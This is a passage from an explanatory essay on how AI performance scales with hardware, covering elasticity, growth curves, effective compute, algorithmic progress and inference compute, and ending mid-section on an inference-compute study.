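# Returns to hardware in AI: logarithmic or superexponential, and why the answer depends on the metric

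## What returns to hardware means

Returns to hardware are an artificial intelligence (AI) system's performance gains when it gets more hardware and its algorithm stays the same. Some writers call these returns extremely poor and others call them explosive, sometimes when describing the same systems in the same year. Much of the disagreement goes away once each side states what it is measuring.

*Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence*, a page published by the research group AI Impacts in December 2017, gives a clear early statement of the question. If an artificial general intelligence (a system that matches people on nearly all mental tasks) reaches some measurable performance p on a quantity of hardware h, how much does p rise when roughly the same algorithm runs on more hardware?

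AI Impacts added a hypothetical case in which each doubling of hardware adds twenty points to a system's IQ. A system twenty points above the smartest human might settle scientific problems that thousands of researchers had worked on without success.

So the same extra hardware could bring slow, steady gains on one measure and what AI Impacts called "much better than exponential gains" on a measure of discovery or economic value. The example is hypothetical. AI Impacts wrote that it had not investigated the question, but it listed possible sources of evidence: existing software, brain size among humans and across animal species, and kinds of computation that only become feasible with more hardware. It cared about the answer because, with strongly rising returns, AI could advance quickly from human level to far beyond it.

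### Compute, metrics and elasticity

Chips differ too much for a count of them to be a useful measure, so researchers usually measure compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running an AI system. The unit is the floating point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more loosely, to mean chips, software and data centres taken together.

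Developers use compute at two stages. Training compute is used once to build a model, by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until the model has picked up the patterns in its data. Inference compute is used each time the finished model runs. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Toby Ord of Oxford University compares more training to giving an employee more years of education, and more inference to giving the employee more time for each task. There is no reason to expect the same returns from both.

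Algorithms also improve, getting more out of each operation. Researchers measure hardware and algorithmic progress together using effective compute, which *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, describes as FLOP adjusted for the growing potency of each operation. Effective compute is useful for tracking the field as a whole, but it isn't enough by itself to answer AI Impacts' question, which assumes a fixed algorithm.

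Measuring the output requires a metric, a rule that turns what a system does into a number. Examples are the percentage of exam questions it gets right and the revenue it earns.

Elasticity is the percentage change in output for a one percent change in compute. For larger changes, it is the logarithm of the factor by which output grew divided by the logarithm of the factor by which compute grew. If four times the compute gives twice the output, the elasticity is log 2 / log 4, or 0.5. An elasticity above 1 means increasing returns, and one below 1 means diminishing returns.

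An elasticity compares percentage changes, and percentages only make sense on a scale where zero means "none". This matters a good deal for test scores. The number of solved problems can meaningfully double, but "twice the IQ" has no clear meaning because an IQ of zero doesn't mean an absence of intelligence. Adding 100 points to every score would lower the elasticity even though no system had changed.

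### The growth curves

Most claims about returns to hardware are claims about which of a few curves performance follows. In the table, C is the number of units of compute, and every curve starts at 1 to make the shapes easy to compare.

| How performance grows with compute | Formula | 1 unit | 2 units | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 + log₂ C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
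| Power law, below proportional | √C | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Proportional | C | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Power law, above proportional | C² | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Exponential | 2^(C − 1) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 |
| Superexponential | C! (1 × 2 × … × C) | 1 | 2 | 24 | 40,320 | about 21 trillion |

With logarithmic returns, every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. AI Impacts' figure of twenty IQ points per doubling is one example. OpenAI's 2024 charts for its o1 model show the same pattern, with accuracy on hard school mathematics rising in a nearly straight line against compute on a logarithmic axis. Ord interprets this as meaning that constant progress of this kind needs exponentially rising compute, and so exponentially rising cost.

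With a power law, every doubling of compute multiplies performance by the same factor. The exponent is the elasticity, 0.5 for the square root and 2 for the square. Only a power law has the same elasticity along its whole curve. In the logarithmic row, elasticity falls from 1.44 at one unit of compute to 0.29 at sixteen, and in the exponential row it rises from 0.69 to about 11.

Saying that performance grows exponentially with compute is a much stronger claim than people often intend. It means that each *added unit* of compute, rather than each doubling, multiplies performance by a fixed factor. In the superexponential row, the factor grows with each unit, so the fourth unit multiplies performance by 4 and the sixteenth by 16. Such a curve eventually overtakes every exponential.

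The names describe how the curves eventually grow, and they can mislead over a short range. At 16 units the logarithmic row is still ahead of the square-root row, which catches up only at about 40 units. Measurements that span a factor of ten in compute may not be enough to tell the two apart.

The answer also depends on which input growth is measured against. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, restated something close to AI Impacts' contrast in his February 2025 blog post *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it, and that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". The second claim is about how value grows with intelligence, not with hardware. If value were exponential in a score, and the score logarithmic in compute, value would follow a power law in compute. Even value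 that grows superexponentially with the score can grow less than exponentially with compute. Compute might still be an excellent investment in that case.

### Growth with hardware and growth over time

Probably the most damaging confusion is between how performance changes with hardware and how it changes from year to year, while hardware is also growing rapidly. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. When compute grows that fast, performance can improve impressively from year to year even if the returns to hardware are poor.

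One line of algebra is enough to see why. Let performance follow a power law, P = k × C^a, where a is the elasticity, and let compute double every d months, so that after t months C = C₀ × 2^(t/d). Then

P = k × C₀^a × 2^(a × t/d).

That is exponential growth in time for any elasticity above zero. The elasticity only sets the pace: performance doubles every d/a months.

The scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 is an extreme case. It relates compute to a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord used the reciprocal of the loss as a measure of accuracy and found that it rises with compute to the power 0.05. Doubling accuracy therefore takes twenty doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. Most people would call these severely diminishing returns. Yet if compute doubles every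 5.2 months and the exponent holds, accuracy on this measure grows exponentially over time, doubling about every eight years and eight months. Ord concludes that progress over time is impressive "even if AI progress as a function of resources is not".

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give a lower, more recent estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured output by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% chance of success. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers had varied the compute but kept the algorithms the same, so the comparison is close to the experiment that AI Impacts described. The estimated elasticity was about 0.45, which means that doubling training compute lengthens the time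 horizon by about 37%. The estimate is based on two families, and the points level off somewhat at the top, so the true curve may bend below a power law.

With an elasticity of 0.45 and Epoch AI's growth rate for compute, hardware alone would double the time horizon roughly every year. The actual doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was about seven months. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, better algorithms account for the difference, because the growth rate of the time horizon equals the elasticity multiplied by the sum of the growth rates of compute and algorithms. They estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year, but they got that figure by solving the same equation for the missing term, so it isn't an independent check on the elasticity.

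If returns are logarithmic, exponentially growing compute adds the same number of points every year. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one ability number, has behaved like this, with the best models gaining 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing that gain by the growth in training compute can't separate the effect of hardware from that of other changes. With 2.3 doublings of training compute a year, the division gives about six points per doubling. But Epoch AI gives a pace of only 6 points a year for models without the "reasoning" technique that arrived that September, which works out to 2.6 points per doubling. Epoch AI fits a single trend to training compute over the whole period since 2020, so something else must have changed as well.

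It is easy to make the same mistake with revenue. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), wrote that revenue "directly tracks available compute". The company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. Treating this as a return to hardware would give an elasticity of almost exactly 1.

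Ord rejected that reading in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026). The effect of compute on revenue depends on how compute translates into capability, how much customers value that capability, how competitors behave and how many new customers are available. He argued that it would be a fluke if these factors together produced an exponent of 1 and kept producing it while the industry changed its methods of scaling. He thought it more likely that revenue determines how much compute the company can afford, and he doubted that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue.

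Ord's argument seems stronger. If two quantities grow exponentially over the same years, the ratio of their growth rates gives a steady "elasticity", whether or not one causes the other. Friar also wrote that more compute in those years would have brought faster adoption and more revenue. That may well be true, but it would be true at any elasticity above zero.

"Superexponential" needs the same care, because much of the writing that uses the word is about growth over time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies what could happen if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. He calls growth super-exponential when it eventually overtakes every exponential, and distinguishes two kinds. Double exponential growth keeps getting faster but stays finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth mathematically becomes infinite at a particular date, though something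 would presumably stop the real process first. For a historical example, *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* plots the logarithm of world population from the year 0 to 1970. The curve bends upward, whereas exponential growth would appear as a straight line.

None of this settles how much performance improves when hardware doubles. If hardware grew double exponentially, performance would too, even with an elasticity of 0.05. If hardware stopped growing, the performance of a system with an elasticity of 2 would stay constant until somebody improved its algorithm.

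### The steps of a careful answer

Someone who has to make or judge a claim about returns to hardware can work through it in this order:

1. Ask what a gain in the score is worth in practice, because a few points can matter very little or a great deal.
2. Fix the input. Training compute, inference compute, effective compute and dollars can each give a different curve for the same system.
3. Choose the scale for the output, and check whether the apparent shape survives a change from percentage correct to error rate or to a rating.
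4. Convert the score into something people want for its own sake: tasks completed, discoveries made, money earned.
5. Test which curve fits the measurements, and over what range of compute.
6. Match the metric to the decision. An investor and a safety regulator may need different ones, and both can be right about the same machine.

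## How a small gain in score can be a large gain in practice

The return on extra hardware depends on how much it raises a test score and how much the higher score increases something people want, such as discoveries or income. If value rises steeply enough with the score, returns that are logarithmic on the test can be enormous in practice.

### Combining the two curves

The hypothetical case from AI Impacts supplies the first curve. Each doubling of hardware adds 20 IQ points, so a system that scores P₀ on C₀ units of compute will, on C units, score

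P = P₀ + 20 × log₂(C/C₀).

AI Impacts gave no formula for the second curve. The simplest assumption is that every 20 points multiply value by the same factor, m:

V = V₀ × m^((P − P₀)/20).

Substituting the first formula into the second makes the 20s cancel, which leaves

V = V₀ × m^(log₂(C/C₀)) = V₀ × (C/C₀)^(log₂ m).

The last step works because m^(log₂ x) = x^(log₂ m), as you can check by taking the logarithm of both sides. So value follows a power law in compute, with elasticity log₂ m.

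Now let hardware grow 64-fold. That is six doublings, so the score rises by 120 points whatever m is.

| Value multiple m per 20 points | Elasticity, log₂ m | Value with 64 times the hardware | Value per unit of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.26 | about 3 times | about 1/21 of what it was |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | about 11 times | about 1/6 of what it was |
| 2 | 1 | 64 times | unchanged |
| 3 | 1.58 | 729 times | about 11 times |
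| 10 | 3.32 | 1,000,000 times | 15,625 times |

A chart of the scores would look identical for every row, so a reader couldn't tell from it whether each unit of hardware had become 21 times less productive or 15,625 times more productive.

The first curve still matters because the returns to hardware depend on how much each doubling of hardware multiplies value. Suppose value rises tenfold for every 20 points, as in the bottom row, but each doubling adds only 5 points. Each doubling then multiplies value by the fourth root of 10, about 1.78, so 64 times the hardware gives about 32 times the value. Ord's finding that accuracy rises very slowly with compute is about the first curve, and a steep enough second curve could make up for that slow rise.

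### Why the break-even multiple is 2

Someone who gets twice the hardware can build a bigger system or run a second copy of the one they have. If the work divides neatly, two copies do twice as much, so the bigger system is better only if it more than doubles the value (m > 2).

AI Impacts used a similar comparison to explain why more-than-proportional returns would matter so much. Suppose a system does one person's work and costs as much as one person. With such returns, a system with twice the hardware would outperform two people for the price of two. AI Impacts suggested that a system at 64 times the price might be "almost incomparably better at thinking". If each doubling of hardware tripled output (m = 3), that system would do the work of 729 people.

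The same reasoning applies to when AI first becomes as cost-effective as people. A system might cost as much as one worker and do a thousandth of a worker's job. If m is 4, value grows as the square of the hardware, so a thousand times the hardware gives a million times the value. The larger system would do the work of a thousand people for what a thousand people cost, so it would be competitive while the small one still looked useless. AI Impacts also described the opposite order of events, in which the first roughly human-like software needs far less hardware than a human's cost would buy. Its owners could then scale it up immediately, perhaps to well beyond human level.

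Two copies of an AI system aren't always twice as useful as one. If one copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem, two independent attempts have a 1.99% chance, so a bigger system must nearly double the single copy's chance to match them. If one copy has a 60% chance, two attempts have an 84% chance, and the bigger system needs only 1.4 times the single copy's chance. On a problem that no copy can solve, extra copies add nothing. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar argued that customers should count the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, oversight and errors, and that a stronger model can then be cheaper than a weak one that needs many attempts.

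Hardware can still be worth buying when m, the multiple by which value grows with each doubling of hardware, is below the break-even level of 2. If m is 1.2 and a system produces $10 of value from $1 of hardware, the first doubling costs another $1 and adds $2 of value. The second costs $2 and adds $2.40. The third costs $4 and adds only $2.88, so the buyer should stop at four times the original hardware. If m is 2 or more, there is no such stopping point as long as the multiple stays constant.

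All of this concerns hardware that runs a system. Training compute is different because the owner of a finished model can copy it without training it again.

### Testing Altman's two claims

In *Three Observations*, Altman claims that intelligence grows logarithmically with resources, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute, and that value grows super-exponentially with intelligence. These claims describe the first and second curves. Because of the claim about value, he sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

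An ordinary exponential second curve might be enough for this conclusion. Investors could keep doubling their investment as long as each doubling multiplied the value by at least 2, and that multiple would not need to grow.

A superexponential second curve is a much stronger claim. Take V = exp(P²) and, to keep the algebra short, measure the score so that P = ln C. Then

V = exp((ln C)²) = C^(ln C).

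The elasticity is now 2 ln C, which rises with compute without limit, so value eventually outgrows every fixed power of C, even C¹⁰. It still grows more slowly than an exponential in compute, because (ln C)² grows more slowly than C. For value to be exponential in compute, the second curve would have to be a double exponential, V = exp(exp(P)).

Even if value grows superexponentially with the score, it can take many doublings of hardware to catch up with the hardware used. Suppose each doubling adds 20 points, and the first 20 points multiply value by 1.25, the next 20 by 1.5, the next by 1.75, and so on. Growth is superexponential because the multiple keeps rising, but after six doublings, 64 times the hardware gives only 37 times the value. Value overtakes hardware at the eighth doubling, when 256 times the hardware gives about 305 times the value. An investor who could afford only six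 doublings would have done better to run more copies of the original system. So even if Altman is right about the shape of the curve, an investor also needs to know where current systems are on it.

His evidence is uneven. He supported the logarithmic claim with scaling laws, which he described as accurate over many orders of magnitude. For his observation in the same post that prices are falling, he cited a roughly 150-fold drop in the price per token (a short piece of text) between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He gave no data for super-exponential value. Instead, he asked readers to imagine 1,000 or a million software agents, each with the skills of an engineer a few years into the job. But agents of the same ability are copies, so at best they illustrate proportional returns, where doubling the number of agents doubles the value.

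OpenAI's own accounts don't fill the gap. Even a naive reading of the revenue and computing figures Friar published gives an elasticity of about 1, meaning that twice the computing goes with about twice the revenue, and Ord's objections to that reading still apply.

In *Abundant Intelligence*, a post from September 2025, Altman wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, AI might figure out how to cure cancer or how to provide customised tutoring for every student on earth. These examples imply quite different second curves. The value of tutoring could rise roughly in proportion to the number of students served, until every student had a tutor, while most of the value of a cure arrives when somebody finds it.

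### Second curves that jump or flatten

Suppose a system is worth 1 until its score has risen 70 points, when it solves an important problem and becomes worth 1,000. Gaining 70 points takes three and a half doublings of hardware, or about 11 times the original amount. Between 8 and 16 times the original hardware, value rises a thousandfold and the measured elasticity is about 10. The average elasticity is about 1.7 between 1 and 64 times, and zero between 16 and 64 times. Each figure is correct for its range, but none helps predict the effect of the next doubling.

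In 2026, the economist Noah Smith reported on his blog, Noahpinion, that an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. This closely resembles the hypothetical case AI Impacts described in 2017. It is evidence about the second curve but not about hardware alone, because algorithms had also improved.

When there are many problems of different difficulty, the jumps blend into a smoother curve. If all the problems are worth the same, the total value doubles every 20 points only if the number of solvable problems also doubles every 20 points. Whether the second curve is exponential therefore depends on how many valuable problems lie just beyond current ability, which no fact about the machine can establish.

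Value can also flatten because a system speeds up only part of the work. Boaz Barak, whom Altman thanked for reviewing drafts of *Three Observations*, tried to trace the path from capability to economic growth in Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025). He was frank about how speculative this was, and called one of his central assumptions "very rough and not really justified". He also presented a simplified model, which he credits to B. Jones, that is useful here. Let ρ be the share of tasks that AI can't do, and let λ be its productivity on the others, with a human counted as 1. Overall productivity is then

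1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ).

However large λ becomes, the result can't exceed 1/ρ.

In the most dramatic row of the table, each doubling of hardware multiplies AI's productivity by 10. If that holds for nine-tenths of the tasks and AI can't do the rest, the formula puts overall productivity at 5.3 times the human level after one doubling, 9.2 times after two and 9.9 times after three. The successive doublings therefore multiply overall productivity by 5.3, 1.7 and 1.1. After six doublings, AI is a million times as productive as people at the tasks it can do, but the whole job still goes less than 10 times as fast. That is well below proportional, since six doublings mean 64 times the hardware. Barak expects the share of tasks that AI can't do to shrink as well, and the outcome depends heavily on how fast it shrinks.

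The history of computing gives a reason to take flattening seriously. In January 2018 the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten wrote on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy that computing power had improved roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades without making people ten billion times happier. He thought that attempts to turn computing into the things people care about most, such as health, had sharply diminishing returns. Ten-billion-fold growth is about 33 doublings, so even if it had made people ten times better off, each doubling would have multiplied their well-being by only about 1.07. Felten didn't measure health or happiness, and most of that computing power ran ordinary software, so this is an analogy for AI, not an estimate.

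Some researchers expect intelligence itself to have diminishing returns. Smith cites François Chollet, who works on measuring AI ability. Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where each improvement matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. Smith also cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that chance causes much of the error in many real tasks and that people already perform close to the limit.

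Smith thinks they may be right about individual minds, but he still expects large productivity gains, partly because data centre owners can run more copies. If he is right, a low multiple would limit the value of bigger systems more than the value of hardware. Anyone who found that m was below 2 could run more copies instead of a bigger system, as long as there was useful work for the copies.

Smith also observed that employment and productivity had changed little by 2026, despite striking gains in AI ability. This could mean that the second curve is flat. It could also mean that regulation and other frictions are delaying the benefits, an explanation he credits to Ruxandra Teslo. A few years of aggregate figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

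### What IQ points mean above the human range

The main objection to the IQ example is that IQ doesn't measure amounts of intelligence. In the classical method, test designers rank people by their total scores, fit the ranks to a bell curve, and label the curve so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. The size of a point therefore depends on the curve the designers chose. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal by stipulation, and that it isn't clear what it would mean for them to be equal in any deeper sense.

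IQ scores are converted from people's ranks, and there are no ranks above the highest human. In a perfect ranking of eight billion people, the top person would have an IQ of about 195. A score 20 points higher would describe roughly one person in 100 trillion, which is more than ten thousand times the world's population. The bell curve can be extended to such a score, but nobody has observed what a person with that score could do. The 64-fold case adds 120 points, or eight standard deviations, so if it starts near the top of the human range, it ends much further above the highest human.

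An AI system's score is hard to interpret even within the human range. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a human test to a language model with attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the arm has no pulse. Scores are comparable between two groups only if members with the same underlying ability have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. The paper's worked example is a personality test, but it applies the argument to intelligence tests too. Without evidence of invariance, a model that scores 130 may be unable to do much of what a person who scores 130 can do.

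Uncertainty about the scale can change the direction of a result. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, Bond and Lang (2012) stretched and compressed the scales of children's test scores without changing any child's rank. In one of the two American surveys they used, plausible changes to the scale reversed the apparent growth of the gap between Black and white children.

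The objection is right about the scale, so calling the returns "logarithmic" establishes much less than it seemed to. As CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) points out, anyone can turn a linearly growing measure into an exponentially growing one by exponentiating it, or do the reverse by taking logarithms. Suppose a critic replaces IQ with a new score, Q = 2^(P/20). Every doubling of hardware now doubles Q, so the score is proportional to hardware. The curve relating value to score also changes, from an exponential to a power law, V ∝ Q^(log₂ m). With m = 10 and 64 times the hardware, Q rises 64-fold and value still rises a millionfold.

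This is true of any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores. It changes both curves but not their composition. The objection therefore doesn't affect the relation between hardware and value or the break-even multiple, since a person can run the same algorithm on twice the hardware and compare what each version produces without referring to IQ. However, the example can't show that m is large. AI Impacts stipulated the great leap in discovery as part of a thought experiment, and because the extra points have no fixed meaning, the argument for a large m depends entirely on that stipulation.

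Taken separately, Altman's two claims each depend on an unstated scale for intelligence. Together they imply that the elasticity of value with respect to resources keeps rising as resources grow, which researchers could test. A constant elasticity would contradict him even if it were well above 1.

The objection also applies to people who infer from a slowly rising score that AI can't have much effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed an extreme example in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). If self-improvement is defined as growth in a system's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce it, then an isolated deterministic system provably improves only as the logarithm of time. He replied that this limits a system's real-world impact only if impact requires growth in Kolmogorov complexity, and he thought it plainly doesn't.

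The time horizon is a score with natural units, so researchers can investigate the second curve, which relates score to value. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the time horizon has an elasticity of about 0.45 with respect to training compute. For value to grow in proportion to training compute, it would have to grow as the time horizon to the power 1/0.45, or about 2.2. Each doubling of the time horizon would then have to make the model about 4.7 times as valuable.

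## What counts as more hardware

Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity of 0.45 is for training compute. If they had compared the same models by money spent or number of chips used, they could have got a quite different figure. The choice of input can even turn diminishing returns into increasing ones.

### Chips, operations and dollars

Counting chips gives the strangest results because chips improve so quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its 2016 launch, adjusted for inflation, and delivers about 200 times the performance. Suppose a company replaces every P100 with a GB300, keeps its algorithm and gets 8 times the output. It has no more chips than before, so the elasticity with respect to chips is undefined. With respect to dollars, the elasticity is log 8 / log 5.5, or 1.2, which means increasing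 returns. With respect to operations, it is log 8 / log 200, or 0.39.

The elasticity for dollars differs from the elasticity for compute only because prices change over time. On any one day, twice the money buys roughly twice the compute, so the two elasticities are the same. But Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 5-fold a year while training costs grow only 3.5-fold. Chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold a year, which is more than enough to explain the 1.43-fold gap. An elasticity estimated from those years would be log 5 / log 3.5, or 1.28, times as high for dollars as for compute. A value of 0.8 for compute would become 1.03 for dollars, which is slightly more than proportional returns.

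Even a count of operations depends on conventions. Chips do more operations per second when they use less precise numbers, and some models use only part of their network for each token. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, suggests counting "logical compute", the work that a plain version of the model would need if it used its whole network at one precision. The energy used is then logical compute divided by an efficiency term, which covers chips, precision, model design and software. This way, engineering gains count as efficiency and don't change the definition of compute. A buyer still needs to know the efficiency, because logical compute alone doesn't determine the price.

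Operations are also a poor guide to how much work a data centre can do with finished models, because that depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the agents' output also grew 4.6-fold, its elasticity would be 1 with respect to the capacity to run them and 1.6 with respect to operations.

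### Separating algorithms from hardware

Effective compute includes software gains that can't be bought from a chip maker, though it is the most tempting input to use because it tracks overall progress so well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by an efficiency gain, the factor by which better software (training data as well as algorithms) has cut the compute needed for a given capability. An analyst who has data only on hardware can easily credit hardware with all the progress.

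Suppose compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 a year. Effective compute then grows 12-fold. If output follows a power law in effective compute with elasticity a, it grows by a factor of 12^a each year. An analyst who credits everything to hardware looks for the elasticity a′ that satisfies 4^a′ = 12^a, and gets

a′ = a × log 12 / log 4 = 1.79 × a.

So the analyst overstates the returns to hardware by 79%. If the true elasticity is 0.45, the analyst reports 0.81, because output grows about 3.1-fold a year when hardware alone would have made it grow 1.9-fold. Any true elasticity above 0.56 would look like increasing returns. The same error affects estimates of logarithmic returns. If each doubling of effective compute adds 10 points, the analyst finds 17.9 points per doubling of hardware.

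Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* gives the older rate of 4-fold a year, for notable models from 2010 to 2022. Epoch AI's current figure is 5-fold a year, with a 90% range of 4 to 6. There is no comparably solid number for algorithms. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 and the caveat that the guess might change from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate, based on the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute.

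For any pair of rates, the overstatement is 1 + log(algorithmic gain) / log(compute growth).

| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Factor by which the naive elasticity is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.43 |
| 5 | 50 | 3.43 |
| 5 | 60 | 3.54 |

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary so widely that subtracting an assumed rate is an unreliable way to find the returns to hardware. They come from comparing released models, few of which have known training compute. Epoch AI gives the absurd example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, that fivefold gain in a month implies algorithmic progress of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year.

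Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, also makes training compute harder to count. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model, BERT, with about 3% of BERT's training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT couldn't have existed. Anyone who reports a distilled model's training compute should state whether the figure includes the compute used to train the larger model.

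### Comparing sizes within one family

A better method is to hold the algorithm fixed by comparing different sizes of model within one family, as Whitfill and colleagues did. Write output as P = k × (A × C)^a, where A is the efficiency gain from algorithms and C is compute. If A is the same for two members of the family, it cancels:

P₂ / P₁ = (C₂ / C₁)^a.

Comparing models of different sizes doesn't require knowing how fast algorithms are improving, but the models need to share the same design, data and training method. Small models distilled from the large one will perform too well for their compute, which makes the estimated elasticity too low.

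A harder problem arises when an algorithm helps large models more than small ones. Suppose A grows with compute, as A₀ × C^b. Output is then proportional to C^(a(1 + b)). Comparing models without the new algorithm gives an elasticity of a, while comparing models with it gives a(1 + b). Each is a correct return to hardware for its own algorithm, but neither can be used to predict how more hardware would affect models using the other.

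*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that this has happened on a large scale. It tries to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It measures efficiency by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old algorithm needs to match the new one.

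The first experiments changed one component at a time in a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. All the improvements tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, together gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

In experiments with Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a better loss of 2.5. Both losses exclude the part that no model can remove. Extending the curves to the compute of 2023 and adding other innovations gave a total gain in compute efficiency of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from switching to the Transformer and from a better rule for dividing compute between model size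 and data. The benefit of both changes depends on scale, and at 10^16 FLOP the same progress in algorithms could be worth only a factor of about 20.

How much credit hardware gets is partly arbitrary because it depends on the order of the changes. Suppose a laboratory moves from a small LSTM to a large Transformer. The algorithm gets credit for a factor of about 8 if the laboratory changes the design first, at the smaller scale, and about 29 if it adds the hardware first. The start and end points are the same in both cases, so the split is meaningful only if it is reported with the amount of compute at which the designs were compared.

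The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger Transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some parts of the network for each token. The efficiency gain of these models grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. This constant gain assumes that a mixture of experts is worth the same factor at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain rises with compute, reaching 20-fold in one of them.

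The experiments support a widening gap between the two designs at small scale, but the larger totals are much less certain. As Epoch AI points out, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so extending them to the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test improvements in training data, which may account for much of the progress.

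How much this matters is disputed, mainly because of forecasts of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms without extra hardware. These forecasts often depend on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If r is above a threshold, the feedback produces an explosion. If past algorithmic gains were large partly because compute was growing, an r estimated from those gains is too high for a world where compute stays fixed.

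Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that argument but thinks the correction is probably small. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model on 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the algorithmic gain appears to be 3.3-fold. For a fair comparison, the company should use the 2026 algorithms to train a model on only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

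On a logarithmic scale, that removes about a quarter of the year's growth. Forethought made a similar correction for 2017 to 2025, using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. It cut the gain from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, removing about half the growth on the same scale. Davidson's correction is smaller because his baseline is only a year old. He is probably right that frequent measurement limits the bias, but his conclusion rests on a guess about how AI companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data. Even removing a quarter of the growth could matter, because existing estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold.

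### More compute for each task

A finished model can also use more compute by working longer on each problem. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) reports a broad test of what this achieves, run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with five separate runs per task under each of two conditions. After each answer, the model received either a right-or-wrong result or a partial score in one condition, and only confirmation that its answer had been saved in the other. In both conditions, it could submit up to 999 answers, and when its record of earlier work grew too long, a summary replaced the older part.

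The researchers measured compute as the total number of tokens the model read and wrote. They allowed far more tokens than usual on some benchmarks and only slightly more on others, so the table also gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, which is the average gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which tokens increased.

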